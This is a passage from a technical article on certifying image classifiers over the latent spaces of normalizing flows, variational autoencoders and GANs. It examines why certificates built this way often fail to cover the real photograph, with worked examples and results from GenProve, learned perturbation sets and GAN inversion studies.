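# Invertible generators and normalizing flows for certifying real test inputs

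## What a certificate over a generator's latent space says about a real image

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a change to the picture too small for a person to notice can change the label. Since about 2017, researchers have therefore worked on proving that a classifier returns the same label when the picture changes, in addition to the older practice of testing it on many pictures.

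The early proofs covered small changes to pixel values. Many changes that matter in use, such as a face aging or turning, or snow covering part of a road sign, have no known simple formula. Researchers therefore take them from a generative model, a network that learns from real pictures how to produce new ones. The proof then holds for pictures the model can produce, so it covers a real photograph only if the model can produce that photograph exactly. Normalizing flows, a family of generative models made of invertible steps, can do this by construction, while most other generators can only produce a close approximation.

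### Certificates and pixel distance

A certificate is a proof, or a claim with a stated error probability, that a model's output stays the same for every input in a specified set. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use nearly this definition and note that the set is often a ball around the input. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio write the general problem as N(x) ∈ Y for all x ∈ X, where N is the network, X is the set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For robustness, Y contains a single label.

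A certificate differs from a test in that it covers every input in a given set. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack, for 200 steps with 10 random restarts. The network still labelled the worst picture from that attack an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limit then found a picture that the network labelled a two.

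The usual choice for X is a ball around x in pixel distance. An ℓ∞ ball contains every image whose pixel values are each within ε of those of x. An ℓ2 ball contains every image for which the square root of the summed squared pixel differences from x is at most ε. Such a ball is easy to write down, and because x is at its centre, the certificate always covers x.

An ℓ2 ball of practical size is too small to include a change of age or pose. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in 1,000 pixels. Making the skin paler across a face changes far more pixels than that. A shift of 8 levels in every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 12. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best classifiers were certifiably correct on 49% of pictures at radius 0.5 and on 12% at radius 3.

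A larger ball would have the wrong shape because balls are convex, so they contain the straight line between any two of their points. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) illustrates the problem with two pictures of a head at different angles. Any convex set that contains both pictures also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is a meaningless double exposure. A classifier may well change its label on that average, and the proof then fails because of an unrealistic image.

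### Latent codes, encoders and decoders

A generative model's decoder, D, maps a latent code z, which is a list of numbers, to a picture D(z). Moving z in certain directions changes the picture in ways that people recognise. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) lists earlier work that found such directions for the pose and expression of a face and for the orientation of beds and cars. The encoder, E, maps a picture x to a code E(x). The difference between x and D(E(x)) is the reconstruction error.

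A latent neighbourhood is a set of codes around E(x) that a certificate covers. Hanspal and Lomuscio use a segment between the codes of two pictures, an interval along latent dimensions that capture a chosen attribute, or a box around a single code. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses the segment of points E(x) + t·a with |t| ≤ ε, where E(x) is the code of one real face and the vector a stands for an attribute such as pale skin. Two endpoints describe this segment completely in latent space, but the decoded pictures lie along a complicated curve in pixel space that no pixel ball describes well.

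How well a real picture fits into this scheme depends on the type of generator.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network that separates generated pictures from real ones, and this training produces no encoder. To place a real photograph in the latent space, a user must either perform GAN inversion (search for a code whose picture is close to the photograph) or train a separate encoder. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, call the step from picture to code straightforward and cite earlier work for it. Their analysis then treats the generated picture as the original image. The step deserves more than a citation because, as they also remark, the set of pictures a generator can produce is much smaller than the space of all pixel values.

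A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, but it only approximately inverts the decoder. The encoder maps a picture to the mean and spread of a normal distribution over codes, and the decoder is trained to return something close to the original picture. The code is usually far shorter than the picture, so detail is lost. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured the reconstruction error of three autoencoders that compress 64 by 64 faces from the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs into a 32-dimensional latent space. The root-mean-square error per pixel was 0.051 to 0.064 on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 6 to 8 brightness levels out of 255. For comparison, Gowal and colleagues certified classifiers of small colour photographs against changes of at most 8 levels per pixel. A reconstruction with an average error of 6 to 8 levels will usually exceed that limit somewhere in the picture.

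A normalizing flow consists of invertible layers, and its decoder D is the exact inverse of its encoder E, so every picture x satisfies x = D(E(x)). Peychev and colleagues chose Glow, a flow in which each layer's inverse has a formula, for this property and because it comes with an encoder. Exact inversion rules out compression, so the latent space must have as many dimensions as the picture has values, which is 12,288 for a 64 by 64 colour picture. The identity holds only in exact arithmetic, so rounding error can break it on a computer.

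### Proofs about infinitely many inputs

A latent neighbourhood contains infinitely many codes, so no procedure can check them one at a time. Systems that certify over latent spaces mostly use bound propagation or randomized smoothing.

Bound propagation pushes a description of the whole set through the network, layer by layer. At each layer the description must contain every value that the layer can give. The simplest description is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. Gowal and colleagues give the rules for boxes:

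- A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds b turns a box with centre μ and half-width r into a box with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of W.
- An increasing activation function acts on the lower and upper limits separately. The most common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

The certificate holds if the output's lower limit for the expected class exceeds its upper limit for every other class. Checking this takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

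These bounds are sound, meaning that any property verified with them holds, but they can be loose. Suppose one layer copies a number between 0.44 and 0.49 into two cells, and the next layer subtracts one cell from the other. The result is always 0, but the boxes give a range from −0.05 to 0.05 because they do not capture the fact that the two cells are equal. This looseness accumulates over many layers, so the method may fail to prove a property that is true.

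Exact verifiers, also called complete verifiers, settle the question either way. They mostly need networks that are piecewise affine, meaning that the function has finitely many pieces and is linear plus a constant on each. ReLU networks have this form. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that many image generators do not, because they end in an S-shaped function such as sigmoid or tanh. For these generators, a verifier has to enclose the curve between straight lines and refine the enclosure where it is too coarse. Network size is another obstacle. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had scaled beyond about 100,000 activations. Line segments are easier to verify than boxes or balls, because a piecewise affine network turns a segment into a chain of segments, which a verifier can follow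 exactly until the chain grows too long.

Randomized smoothing obtains its guarantee from sampling. It starts from any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input. The noise is normal with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most likely label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns the same label everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

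R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates bounds on them from samples, and the certificate carries a stated error probability. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which makes smoothing usable on very large networks. The guarantee belongs to g, however, and a user who deploys f alone does not have it.

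The noise can also be added to a latent code. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applies smoothing to a GAN's latent codes, and the resulting certificate concerns the image the GAN generates from the code. Peychev and colleagues use center smoothing, a related method for networks that return a vector instead of a label. It yields a centre and a radius such that, with a stated probability, the smoothed outputs for the whole neighbourhood lie within that radius of the centre.

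### The gap between the decoded set and the real image

Let Z be a latent neighbourhood around E(x), and let N be a classifier that takes pictures. The certificate states that

N(D(z)) = c for every z in Z.

D(Z) is the set of all pictures that D produces from codes in Z. The certificate means that N(x′) = c for every picture x′ in D(Z), so it implies N(x) = c only if x belongs to D(Z). The code E(x) lies in Z, so D(Z) always contains the reconstruction D(E(x)). If the reconstruction error is zero, the reconstruction is x and the certificate covers the real image. Otherwise, another code in Z might still produce x, but someone would have to find that code and show that it lies in Z.

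In a two-pixel example of this failure, N returns class 1 when the first pixel exceeds 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. E encodes an image as the average of its two pixels, and D sets both pixels to that value. The real image is (0.52, 0.41), which N puts in class 1. Its code is 0.465, so its reconstruction is (0.465, 0.465). The latent neighbourhood contains all codes within 0.025 of 0.465. These decode to images whose first pixel is between 0.44 and 0.49, so N returns class 0 for all of them. The certificate for class 0 is therefore valid over the neighbourhood, even though N puts the real image in class 1.

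The proof is correct, and tighter bounds or more samples would give the same answer. A wider neighbourhood would still not include the real image, (0.52, 0.41), because this decoder only produces images whose two pixels are equal.

Running N once on the real image would expose the mismatch, and anyone who relies on such a certificate should do this. But even if N(x) agrees with c, the certified images are still variations of the reconstruction. If the reconstruction of a face has lost a scar or the texture of the skin, a certificate about age covers an older version of the smoothed face, but not an older version of the face in the photograph.

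Wong and Kolter (2020) quantify the distance in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*. For a real altered picture x̃, a learned set has approximation error at most δ if it contains some picture x′ whose distance to x̃ is below δ. They note that pixel balls have an approximation error of zero. A small δ suggests that the generator is accurate, but the classifier may still label x̃ and x′ differently, since its output can change within a very short distance. In the two-pixel example, the nearest certified value of the first pixel is 0.49, only 0.03 away from the real one. A further proof has to cover that distance, for instance by adding a pixel ball around each decoded picture.

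Zero reconstruction error brings x into the certified set but does not ensure that the rest of the set contains the right variations of x. Wu and colleagues concede that their guarantee is only as good as the generator in the specification, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the concession in the same words. Peychev and colleagues, who use a flow, similarly admit that codes outside their segment may decode to pictures that a person would consider similar to x. The difficulty extends beyond images. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025), on physical systems that change over time, reports no earlier latent-space method that guarantees the correctness of both the translation of the specification into the latent space and the dynamics learned there.

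### Through the decoder or after the encoder

Latent-space certificates come in two designs, and each depends on a different inverse identity.

To certify an ordinary image classifier N through the decoder, the analyst joins D and N into one network and analyses it over Z, as in the example above. D(E(x)) must equal x so that the certified pictures include the real image. Hanspal and Lomuscio also note that, in earlier systems of this type, the analysis may leave out the original image unless the decoder exactly inverts the encoder.

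A certificate after the encoder applies to a model that begins with the encoder E and computes M(x) = C(E(x)), where C is everything that follows E. The analyst proves that C(z) = c for every z in Z, without analysing the decoder D. This covers the real image x whatever its reconstruction error, because M depends on x only through E(x), which lies in Z. It may not cover the image's decoded neighbours. Given a decoded picture D(z), the model computes C(E(D(z))), whereas the proof was about C(z). The two agree if E(D(z)) = z. Peychev and colleagues use this step explicitly. Their theorem assumes a bijective generative model, and their proof begins by noting that every decoded picture in the set encodes back into the latent segment, since E is the inverse of D.

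A small change to the two-pixel example shows what happens without the identity. Suppose the encoder still averages the pixels, but the decoder is slightly too bright, so that both pixels of D(z) equal z + 0.04. Suppose also that C returns class 1 when the code exceeds 0.5. C returns class 0 for every code from 0.44 to 0.49, so the certificate over that range is valid, and M does put the real image in class 0. But the code 0.47 decodes to the picture (0.51, 0.51), which has code 0.51, so M puts it in class 1. An auditor who looked at decoded pictures to see which variations the certificate covers would be misled.

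The identity E(D(z)) = z is easier to satisfy than D(E(x)) = x. A continuous encoder with fewer outputs than the picture has values must send some different pictures to the same code, so D(E(x)) = x cannot hold for every picture. The original two-pixel model satisfies E(D(z)) = z for every code, since the average of two equal pixels is the code they came from, but it still fails to reconstruct the real image. A compressing autoencoder could therefore support a certificate after the encoder in principle, if its training made E(D(z)) = z exact. Ordinary training does not, and Hanspal and Lomuscio tried an extra training term that pushes the encoder and decoder towards being inverses. A flow satisfies both identities because E and D are inverse functions between spaces of equal dimension.

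A certificate through the decoder can apply to a classifier that is already in use, but the analysis has to cover D as well as N, and D can account for much of the computation. A certificate after the encoder doesn't require analysing D, but it applies only to models built on E, so an organisation that wants one for an existing classifier has to retrain the classifier on latent codes or replace it.

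## Variational autoencoders: GenProve and learned perturbation sets

GenProve is a verifier from ETH Zurich that certifies an image classifier through the decoder of an autoencoder. Mirman and colleagues published it in 2020 as ApproxLine and presented it as the first tool to verify a classifier over interpolations in a generator's latent space. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues renamed it GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021). Its certificates cover the images that the decoder produces, which include approximate copies of the user's photographs but not the photographs themselves. Wong and Kolter (2020) gave their generator the real photograph as an extra input, which can preserve more of its detail but still does not guarantee an exact copy.

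### GenProve: certifying the segment between two photographs

The user starts with two real pictures, a and b, for example a photograph of a face turned to one side and its mirror image. The encoder maps them to the codes E(a) and E(b), and the points E(a) + α(E(b) − E(a)), with α between 0 and 1, form the line segment between these codes in latent space. Decoding a point near the middle usually gives a head at an intermediate angle. GenProve passes the whole segment through the decoder D and then through the classifier N.

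In the experiments on faces, N is an attribute detector with 40 outputs, one for each attribute in CelebA's labels, such as "bald" or "young". A positive output means that the attribute is present. For each attribute i, GenProve can try to prove that the output keeps the same sign along the whole segment. If the sign changes somewhere, GenProve can still bound the consistent fraction

C = Pr( sign N(D(e))ᵢ = t ),

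where e is a uniformly random point on the segment and t is the sign at the first endpoint, D(E(a)). The result is a pair of limits, l and u, with l ≤ C ≤ u. Although C is a probability, the limits do not come from sampling, so they carry no error probability.

A bounded fraction is more informative than a failed proof, but it is a fraction of length in latent space. C = 0.9 therefore does not mean that the classifier correctly classifies 90% of real heads at intermediate angles.

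A ReLU network turns a line segment into a chain of segments, which GenProve computes layer by layer. At each layer it finds the points where the input of a ReLU crosses zero, cuts the segment there, and maps the endpoints of each piece to the next layer. Each piece has a weight equal to its share of the original segment. A decoder can create too many pieces to fit in memory. Before each convolutional layer, GenProve therefore simplifies chains with more than 1,000 nodes by replacing runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes that enclose them. Each box gets the total weight of its pieces. GenProve propagates the boxes with interval arithmetic and keeps tracking the remaining segments exactly. At the output, a box adds its weight to the lower limit l only if all of it has the right sign, and to the upper limit u if any of it does. A segment adds the weight of the part with the right sign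 to both limits. The gap between l and u is therefore the total weight of the boxes that straddle the decision boundary.

### Results on faces and digits

Mirman and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 64 by 64 pixel CelebA faces, with 32 or 64 latent dimensions. Some were VAEs, and others, which they call CycleAE, adapted CycleGAN, a network designed to translate pictures from one style to another. The decoder has 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector has 24,676.

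The main comparison used a CycleAE with 32 latent dimensions and 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same celebrity with the same attribute labels. GenProve's limits were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it needed under 30 seconds. Three other methods did worse under the same limits of 60 seconds and one graphics card:

- Tracking every segment exactly often exhausted the card's memory.
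- Sampling, at 99.99% confidence, often ran out of time.
- A verifier based on zonotopes, a family of convex shapes more flexible than boxes, was the fastest but proved nothing.

A second test used smaller networks and a VAE on MNIST's handwritten digits, which let two more precise convex methods finish without running out of memory. They also proved nothing, because of the double exposures described earlier. Exact tracking succeeded on every pair but took more than twice as long as GenProve.

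Two further experiments are more relevant to an auditor. In the first, Mirman and colleagues encoded one photograph and its mirror image and compared four autoencoders. They proved that 32 of the 40 attributes keep the correct sign along the whole segment between the two encodings. Every attribute without a proof changed sign somewhere on the segment, so these failures were not due to loose bounds. Calculating the consistent fraction took less than 50 seconds each time, and its upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.000003.

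The second experiment added a moustache. The researchers computed a latent direction for "moustache" from about 80,000 training pictures and moved the code of one face along it. They proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stay the same throughout. "No beard" does change, with a consistent fraction between 0.83522 and 0.83528. The researchers had expected this attribute to be independent of the moustache. The detector, the decoder or the direction itself may be responsible for the change, but the proof does not show which, because it applies to all three together.

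Proofs over the whole segment appear to be much rarer than tight bounds on the fraction. According to Hanspal and Lomuscio, the 2021 version of GenProve deterministically verified 23.8% of its queries for a classifier with 64,000 activations.

### The photographs lie outside the certified segment

In the head-turning experiment, the certified pictures run from the reconstruction of the photograph to the reconstruction of its mirror image. Mirman and colleagues show this by printing each series of interpolated faces with the original photographs at the two ends and the reconstructions next to them. The photographs are inputs to the encoder, and the verifier never passes them to the classifier.

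The reference sign t also comes from a reconstruction. If the decoder blurs away a pair of glasses, t is "no glasses", and C can equal 1 even though the detector finds glasses in the photograph. In the moustache experiment, the researchers took the reference from the photograph's label instead. This catches reconstructions with the wrong attribute, but the certified pictures are still decoder outputs.

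How much this matters depends on what the user wants to verify. Mirman and colleagues list three goals: checking a generator against a trusted classifier, checking a classifier against a trusted generator, and checking that the two are consistent when the user trusts neither. In the first and third cases, the decoded pictures are the right ones to examine. The user wants to draw a conclusion about photographs only in the second case, where trusting the generator has to include trusting its reconstructions.

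A poor decoder can also make a certificate easier to obtain. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that if a decoder does not reproduce variations in an attribute, verification may wrongly suggest that the classifier is invariant to that attribute. For example, a decoder that never generates glasses would yield a proof that glasses do not affect the classifier. Before relying on such a proof, the user should check that the intended change appears in images decoded along the segment.

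A better decoder reduces this risk but takes more computation to verify. Mirman and colleagues observe that better generative models produce more segments, and suggest thinking of the number of segments as the model's "generative resolution". Hanspal and Lomuscio tried three verification pipelines, with decoders of increasing depth, on 64 by 64 pixel images of faces. The number of activations rose from about 5,000 to 200,000, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.064 to 0.051. With the largest decoder, their verifier proved none of 100 queries. Their networks and verifier differed from GenProve's, but the results suggest that a compressing decoder is unlikely to reach zero error by growing larger.

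### Perturbation sets learned from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter start from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x, such as the same photograph in fog. Their generator g takes the picture x as well as a latent code z, and they define the perturbation set of x as

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

Since g takes x directly as input, the code only has to describe the perturbation. Wong and Kolter say this avoids the blurriness usually associated with VAEs, because the model learns perturbations rather than the underlying image.

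They propose two conditions for judging such a set. The first, the necessary subset property, requires the approximation error defined earlier to stay below a small δ. It matters most for certificates, because a set without this property can miss the alterations the user cares about. The second, sufficient likelihood, requires that random codes give x̃ a high enough average probability. It matters when drawing training examples from the set.

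Both conditions allow an error. A set can satisfy the first one with δ = 0.01 and contain neither x̃ nor x.

The generator is a conditional VAE. Its prior network takes x and returns a mean and a spread for the codes of x's likely alterations. Its posterior network also takes the altered image x̃ and returns a mean and a spread for the code of that alteration. The decoder turns a code and x into an image. Training reduces the difference between the decoded image and x̃ and keeps the posterior distribution close to the prior one, so that codes near the prior mean produce realistic alterations. Wong and Kolter measure the radius ε after shifting and scaling the codes by the prior mean and spread, which makes the latent set an ordinary ball.

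Their first theorem links this training to the approximation error. For one pair, let A be an upper bound on the average of ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² over codes from the posterior distribution. Let the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, be at most half the sum of K₁, …, K_k, one bound for each latent dimension. Choose any α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution in k dimensions. Then the set with radius

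ε = B·r + √(K₁ + … + K_k)

contains a picture x′ with

‖x′ − x̃‖² ≤ A / (1 − α).

B depends on the K values and approaches 1 as they approach 0.

The proof has two steps:

1. Consider the ball around the posterior mean that holds a share 1 − α of the probability. If every code in it had a squared error above A/(1 − α), the average over all codes would exceed A. At least one code in the ball must therefore do better.
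2. That code lies near the posterior mean, whereas S(x) is a ball around the prior mean. The bounds on the divergence limit how far apart the means are and how much the spreads differ. The triangle inequality then gives the radius ε.

With α = 0.5, for instance, some picture in the set has a squared distance to x̃ of at most twice the average. The bound reaches zero only if A does, which would require perfect reconstruction, and Wong and Kolter warn that VAEs may not reach the theoretical limit in practice. The theorem also applies to a single pair, and calculating A requires x̃, so for a new photograph without a known altered version, the user has to rely on the model's errors on other pairs.

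A second theorem bounds the average squared error over random codes in the set, but the bound includes an extra factor that grows exponentially with r and the K values. Neither theorem bounds the largest error in the set. Wong and Kolter explain why using an error function that is zero except for a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². Its average is below 1/a, so a tall spike can have almost no effect on training. The set may thus contain a few pictures that don't resemble any real alteration. A certificate over the set is still valid, but the classifier may fail on those pictures, which would prevent a proof.

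### Measured errors

Wong and Kolter tested three kinds of alteration. The errors below are mean squared errors, averaged over the values in a picture and over the test set. The first error column is for the closest picture found in the learned perturbation set, and the second is for random pictures from that set.

| Pictures | Alterations | Closest picture | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Rotation, scaling and shifting | 0.11 | 0.54 |
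| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Photographs of scenes | 25 lighting conditions | 0.006 | 0.049 |

Gradient search can find a better code than the one the posterior network proposes. For the lighting data, 50 steps reduced the error from 0.019 to 0.006. A user who has both pictures can therefore improve the match without retraining, but the remaining error was still well above zero. It also rose with resolution, from 0.006 at 125 by 187 pixels to 0.009 at 500 by 750.

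The set need not contain the original photograph either. For CIFAR-10, the lowest errors came from training on pairs in which x is always the clean picture and x̃ a corrupted one, so the clean picture never appears as a target. When the researchers included clean pictures among the targets, the radius needed for the set rose from 28 to 34, and the error of the closest picture, measured using the gradient search, rose from 0.006 to 0.010.

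### Certified accuracies

To obtain certificates, Wong and Kolter apply randomized smoothing to the latent code. They decode each noisy code together with x and classify the result. Each certificate uses 10,000 samples and has an error probability of 0.1%. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test pictures that are classified correctly and certified at three latent radii, which contain the codes of about 25%, 50% and 75% of the real corruptions.

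| Noise σ | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% at radius 2.7 equals the accuracy on clean pictures, so every correctly classified picture would have to be certified up to that radius. This is possible, but the figure could also be a copying error in the published table.

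The latent radius determines which corruptions are covered, because different corruptions lie at different distances from the centre. According to Wong and Kolter, a radius of 3.9 largely covers defocus blur and JPEG compression, but even a radius of 5 leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. The 39.4% figure therefore applies to the milder corruptions, and the weather effects that motivated much of this research have no certificate.

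No picture received a certificate at radius 10.2, although a classifier that Wong and Kolter trained against attacks in latent space still labelled 55.6% of pictures correctly under attack at that radius. They suspect the noise is the reason. They describe its samples as about 23 units long, which is close to the edge of a set with radius 28. That length fits a standard deviation of 1 in a latent space of about 500 dimensions. At σ = 3.19 the samples would be about 71 units long, so most would fall far outside the set, where the decoder has had little training.

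The task for the lighting data was to label each pixel with its material. The smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting, and 12.4% had a certificate at radius 7.35, which covers half of the lighting changes.

These certificates also need an inverse that the method does not supply. The smoothing theorem keeps x fixed and moves the centre of the noise from 0 to a code v. It compares votes over pictures g(u, x) with votes over g(u + v, x), where u is the noise. A deployed system receives only the altered picture x̃ = g(v, x). If it runs the same procedure on x̃, it votes over pictures g(u, x̃), which the theorem covers only if they match g(u + v, x).

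Pixel noise satisfies this condition, since (x + v) + u = x + (v + u). So does an ideal rotation, because turning a picture twice adds the angles. But adding snow to a snowy photograph does not generally give the same result as adding a different kind of snow to the clean one. To use the certificate on x̃, the system would have to recover both x and v from x̃.

### Widening the set by a pixel ball

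An obvious repair is to certify a ball of pixel changes around every decoded picture. Let ρ be at least the ℓ2 distance between x and its reconstruction D(E(x)). If N returns the same label for all images within ρ of any D(z) with z in the latent neighbourhood, the certificate covers x. This is sound for any decoder, and the user can measure the ρ needed for each photograph.

The difficulty is the size of ρ. The most accurate of Hanspal and Lomuscio's three face decoders has a root-mean-square error of 0.051 on a scale from −1 to 1. If this is an average over all 12,288 values of a picture, including the three colour channels, then

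ρ = 0.051 × √12,288 ≈ 5.65,

or about 2.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the published error instead combines the three channels of each pixel into one distance, ρ is about 1.63 on that scale. Both are typical sizes, and a photograph with an above-average error needs a wider ball.

Classifiers rarely have certificates this wide. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had certificates at radius 3 for only 12% of pictures. Those pictures also have about 12 times as many values as a 64 by 64 face, so the same radius allows a much smaller change per value.

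A radius of 2.83 is demanding under the smoothing formula. With 10,000 samples and an error probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 3.2σ, so the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 0.88 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Few details of a small face survive that much noise. More samples would help only slightly, because the multiple of σ grows very slowly with their number.

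For some attributes, no verifier could prove that an accurate detector's answer is constant, because the correct answer changes inside the ball. A patch of 14 by 3 pixels is roughly the size of a moustache in a face that fills the frame. Darkening it by 64 brightness levels out of 255 changes the image by about 2.82 in ℓ2 distance, which is just inside the ball. A detector that detects the moustache must therefore give different answers within the ball, so only a detector that misses it can be proved constant.

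The ball also removes GenProve's main advantage, its ability to follow a segment exactly. That ability depends on the segment having one dimension, but a segment with a pixel ball around it has 12,288. The smallest box around a ball of radius 2.83 extends 2.83 in each direction for every pixel value, which is more than the full range from black to white. Smoothing would avoid the box, but it certifies the ball around one picture at a time. The user would have to choose finitely many decoded pictures, prove that every other decoded picture lies within some distance of one of them, and add that distance to the radius.

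The repair is therefore sound, but it is useless in two situations. In the first, ρ exceeds the largest radius that anyone can certify for N, so there is no certificate. In the second, a certificate exists, but the ball around D(E(x)) already contains every decoded picture in the neighbourhood. The latent space then adds little, and a larger pixel ball would have served the same purpose.

A 64 by 64 colour decoder would need a root-mean-square error of about 0.009 on the scale from −1 to 1 to fit within a radius of 0.5, at which the ImageNet classifiers still had certificates for about half of their pictures. That error is slightly more than one brightness level out of 255, and less than a fifth of the 0.051 above. Learned perturbation sets do not clearly do better. A mean squared error of 0.005 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture is an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9 if the values run from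 0 to 1. If the values were first rescaled to unit variance, as is common, the distance is about 1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Even a ball of practical size that is certain to cover x might miss real variations of x, such as a photograph of the same person ten years older. The ball has to cover these too, but in most cases no such photograph exists, so nobody can measure how far the decoder's version is from the real one.

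The user can include x with less computation by calculating the residual x − D(E(x)) once and adding it to every decoded picture. The set then contains x exactly, and the verifier only has to handle an added constant. Blending the residuals of GenProve's two photographs along the segment would include both photographs and keep the set one-dimensional. However, the other pictures can be wrong, because the residual holds details that the decoder lost, such as a scar or the edge of a pair of glasses, at their positions in the photograph. These details stay roughly where they belong when only the skin tone changes, but when the head turns, they remain in their old place while the face moves.

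## GANs: GCert, AuditAI and the inversion of real images

Unlike an autoencoder, a GAN learns no encoder, so anyone who wants a certificate for a photograph must first search for its latent code, and usually no exact code exists. GCert, which Yuan and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2023, certifies a classifier through the generator and assumes the code is already known. AuditAI, the 2021 framework in *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, avoids part of this problem by starting certification from an encoder's output.

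### Why most photographs have no latent code

Suppose a generator G takes k numbers and returns a picture with n values, where k is smaller than n. The pictures G can produce form a set of at most k dimensions. This set has no volume in the n-dimensional space of pictures, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness has no volume in a room, so a picture chosen at random from pixel space almost certainly lies outside it.

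Yuan and colleagues rely on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that meaningful pictures lie on a low-dimensional surface. Even if this is roughly true, camera noise changes each pixel separately and so moves a photograph off any such surface.

StyleGAN, a widely used GAN for faces, has latent codes with far fewer dimensions than an image. A single code of 512 numbers controls its layers. The extended latent space W+ gives each of 18 layers its own 512 numbers, or 9,216 in total. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values.

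In *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore treat inversion as lossy compression, in which a code this short inevitably loses information. Reconstructed faces keep the general layout and the features that most training faces share, but often lose the background, make-up, shadows and accessories. Earlier methods failed to faithfully reproduce one of the paper's test photographs, in which a hand partly covers the face.

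### Searching for the closest code

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, define the task as finding

z* = argmin L(G(z), x),

where L measures the difference between the generated picture and the photograph x, for example pixel by pixel. The definition asks for the closest picture and does not require the difference to be zero. They divide the methods into three families:

- Optimization starts from some code and improves it step by step for one photograph. It is usually accurate but slow.
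- A trained encoder maps any photograph to a code in a single pass. It is fast but usually less accurate.
- Hybrid methods take the encoder's code as a starting point and refine it by optimization.

*MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods on the test set of CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. The table shows six of them. The brightness levels are converted from the paper's L2 error, assuming it is the mean squared difference on a scale from −1 to 1, as is common in this literature.

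| Method | How it works | L2 error | Typical error in levels out of 255 | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4e | Encoder, designed for editing | 0.047 | 28 | 0.034 |
| pSp | Encoder | 0.034 | 24 | 0.034 |
| HyperStyle | Encoder that also adjusts the generator's weights | 0.022 | 19 | 0.275 |
| PTI | Optimizes the code, then the generator's weights | 0.008 | 11 | 124 |
| StyleFeatureEditor | Encoder that also supplies a feature map | 0.002 | 6 | 0.070 |
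| MambaStyle | Encoder that also supplies a feature map | 0.001 | 4 | 0.023 |

Wang and colleagues compared GAN inversion methods on 1,500 CelebA-HQ pictures. Optimizing a W+ code took 156 seconds per picture and gave a mean absolute error of 0.0636. The pSp and e4e encoders each took 0.11 seconds, with errors of 0.0789 and 0.0919. Wang and colleagues' own encoder, which adds information about the lost details, took 0.24 seconds and had an error of 0.0617.

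None of these errors is small enough for a certificate. A reconstruction rounds to the original 8-bit photograph only if every value is within half a brightness level. Under the same assumption about scale, MambaStyle's error is an ℓ2 distance of about 7 for a 256 by 256 picture with values from 0 to 1. Classifier certificates rarely cover a radius close to that, so adding a pixel ball works no better here than for autoencoders.

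The most accurate methods also change what a verifier has to analyse. PTI produces a slightly different generator for every photograph, and each one has to be verified separately. MambaStyle adds a feature map, a large array of numbers that enters StyleGAN at one of its inner layers. A separate network recalculates this map for every edit, so a certificate through the decoder would have to cover that network as well.

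### Fidelity against editability

A certificate requires an accurate code for x, and the codes around it must decode to plausible variations of x. Image-editing researchers call this second property editability, and several have found that it conflicts with accuracy.

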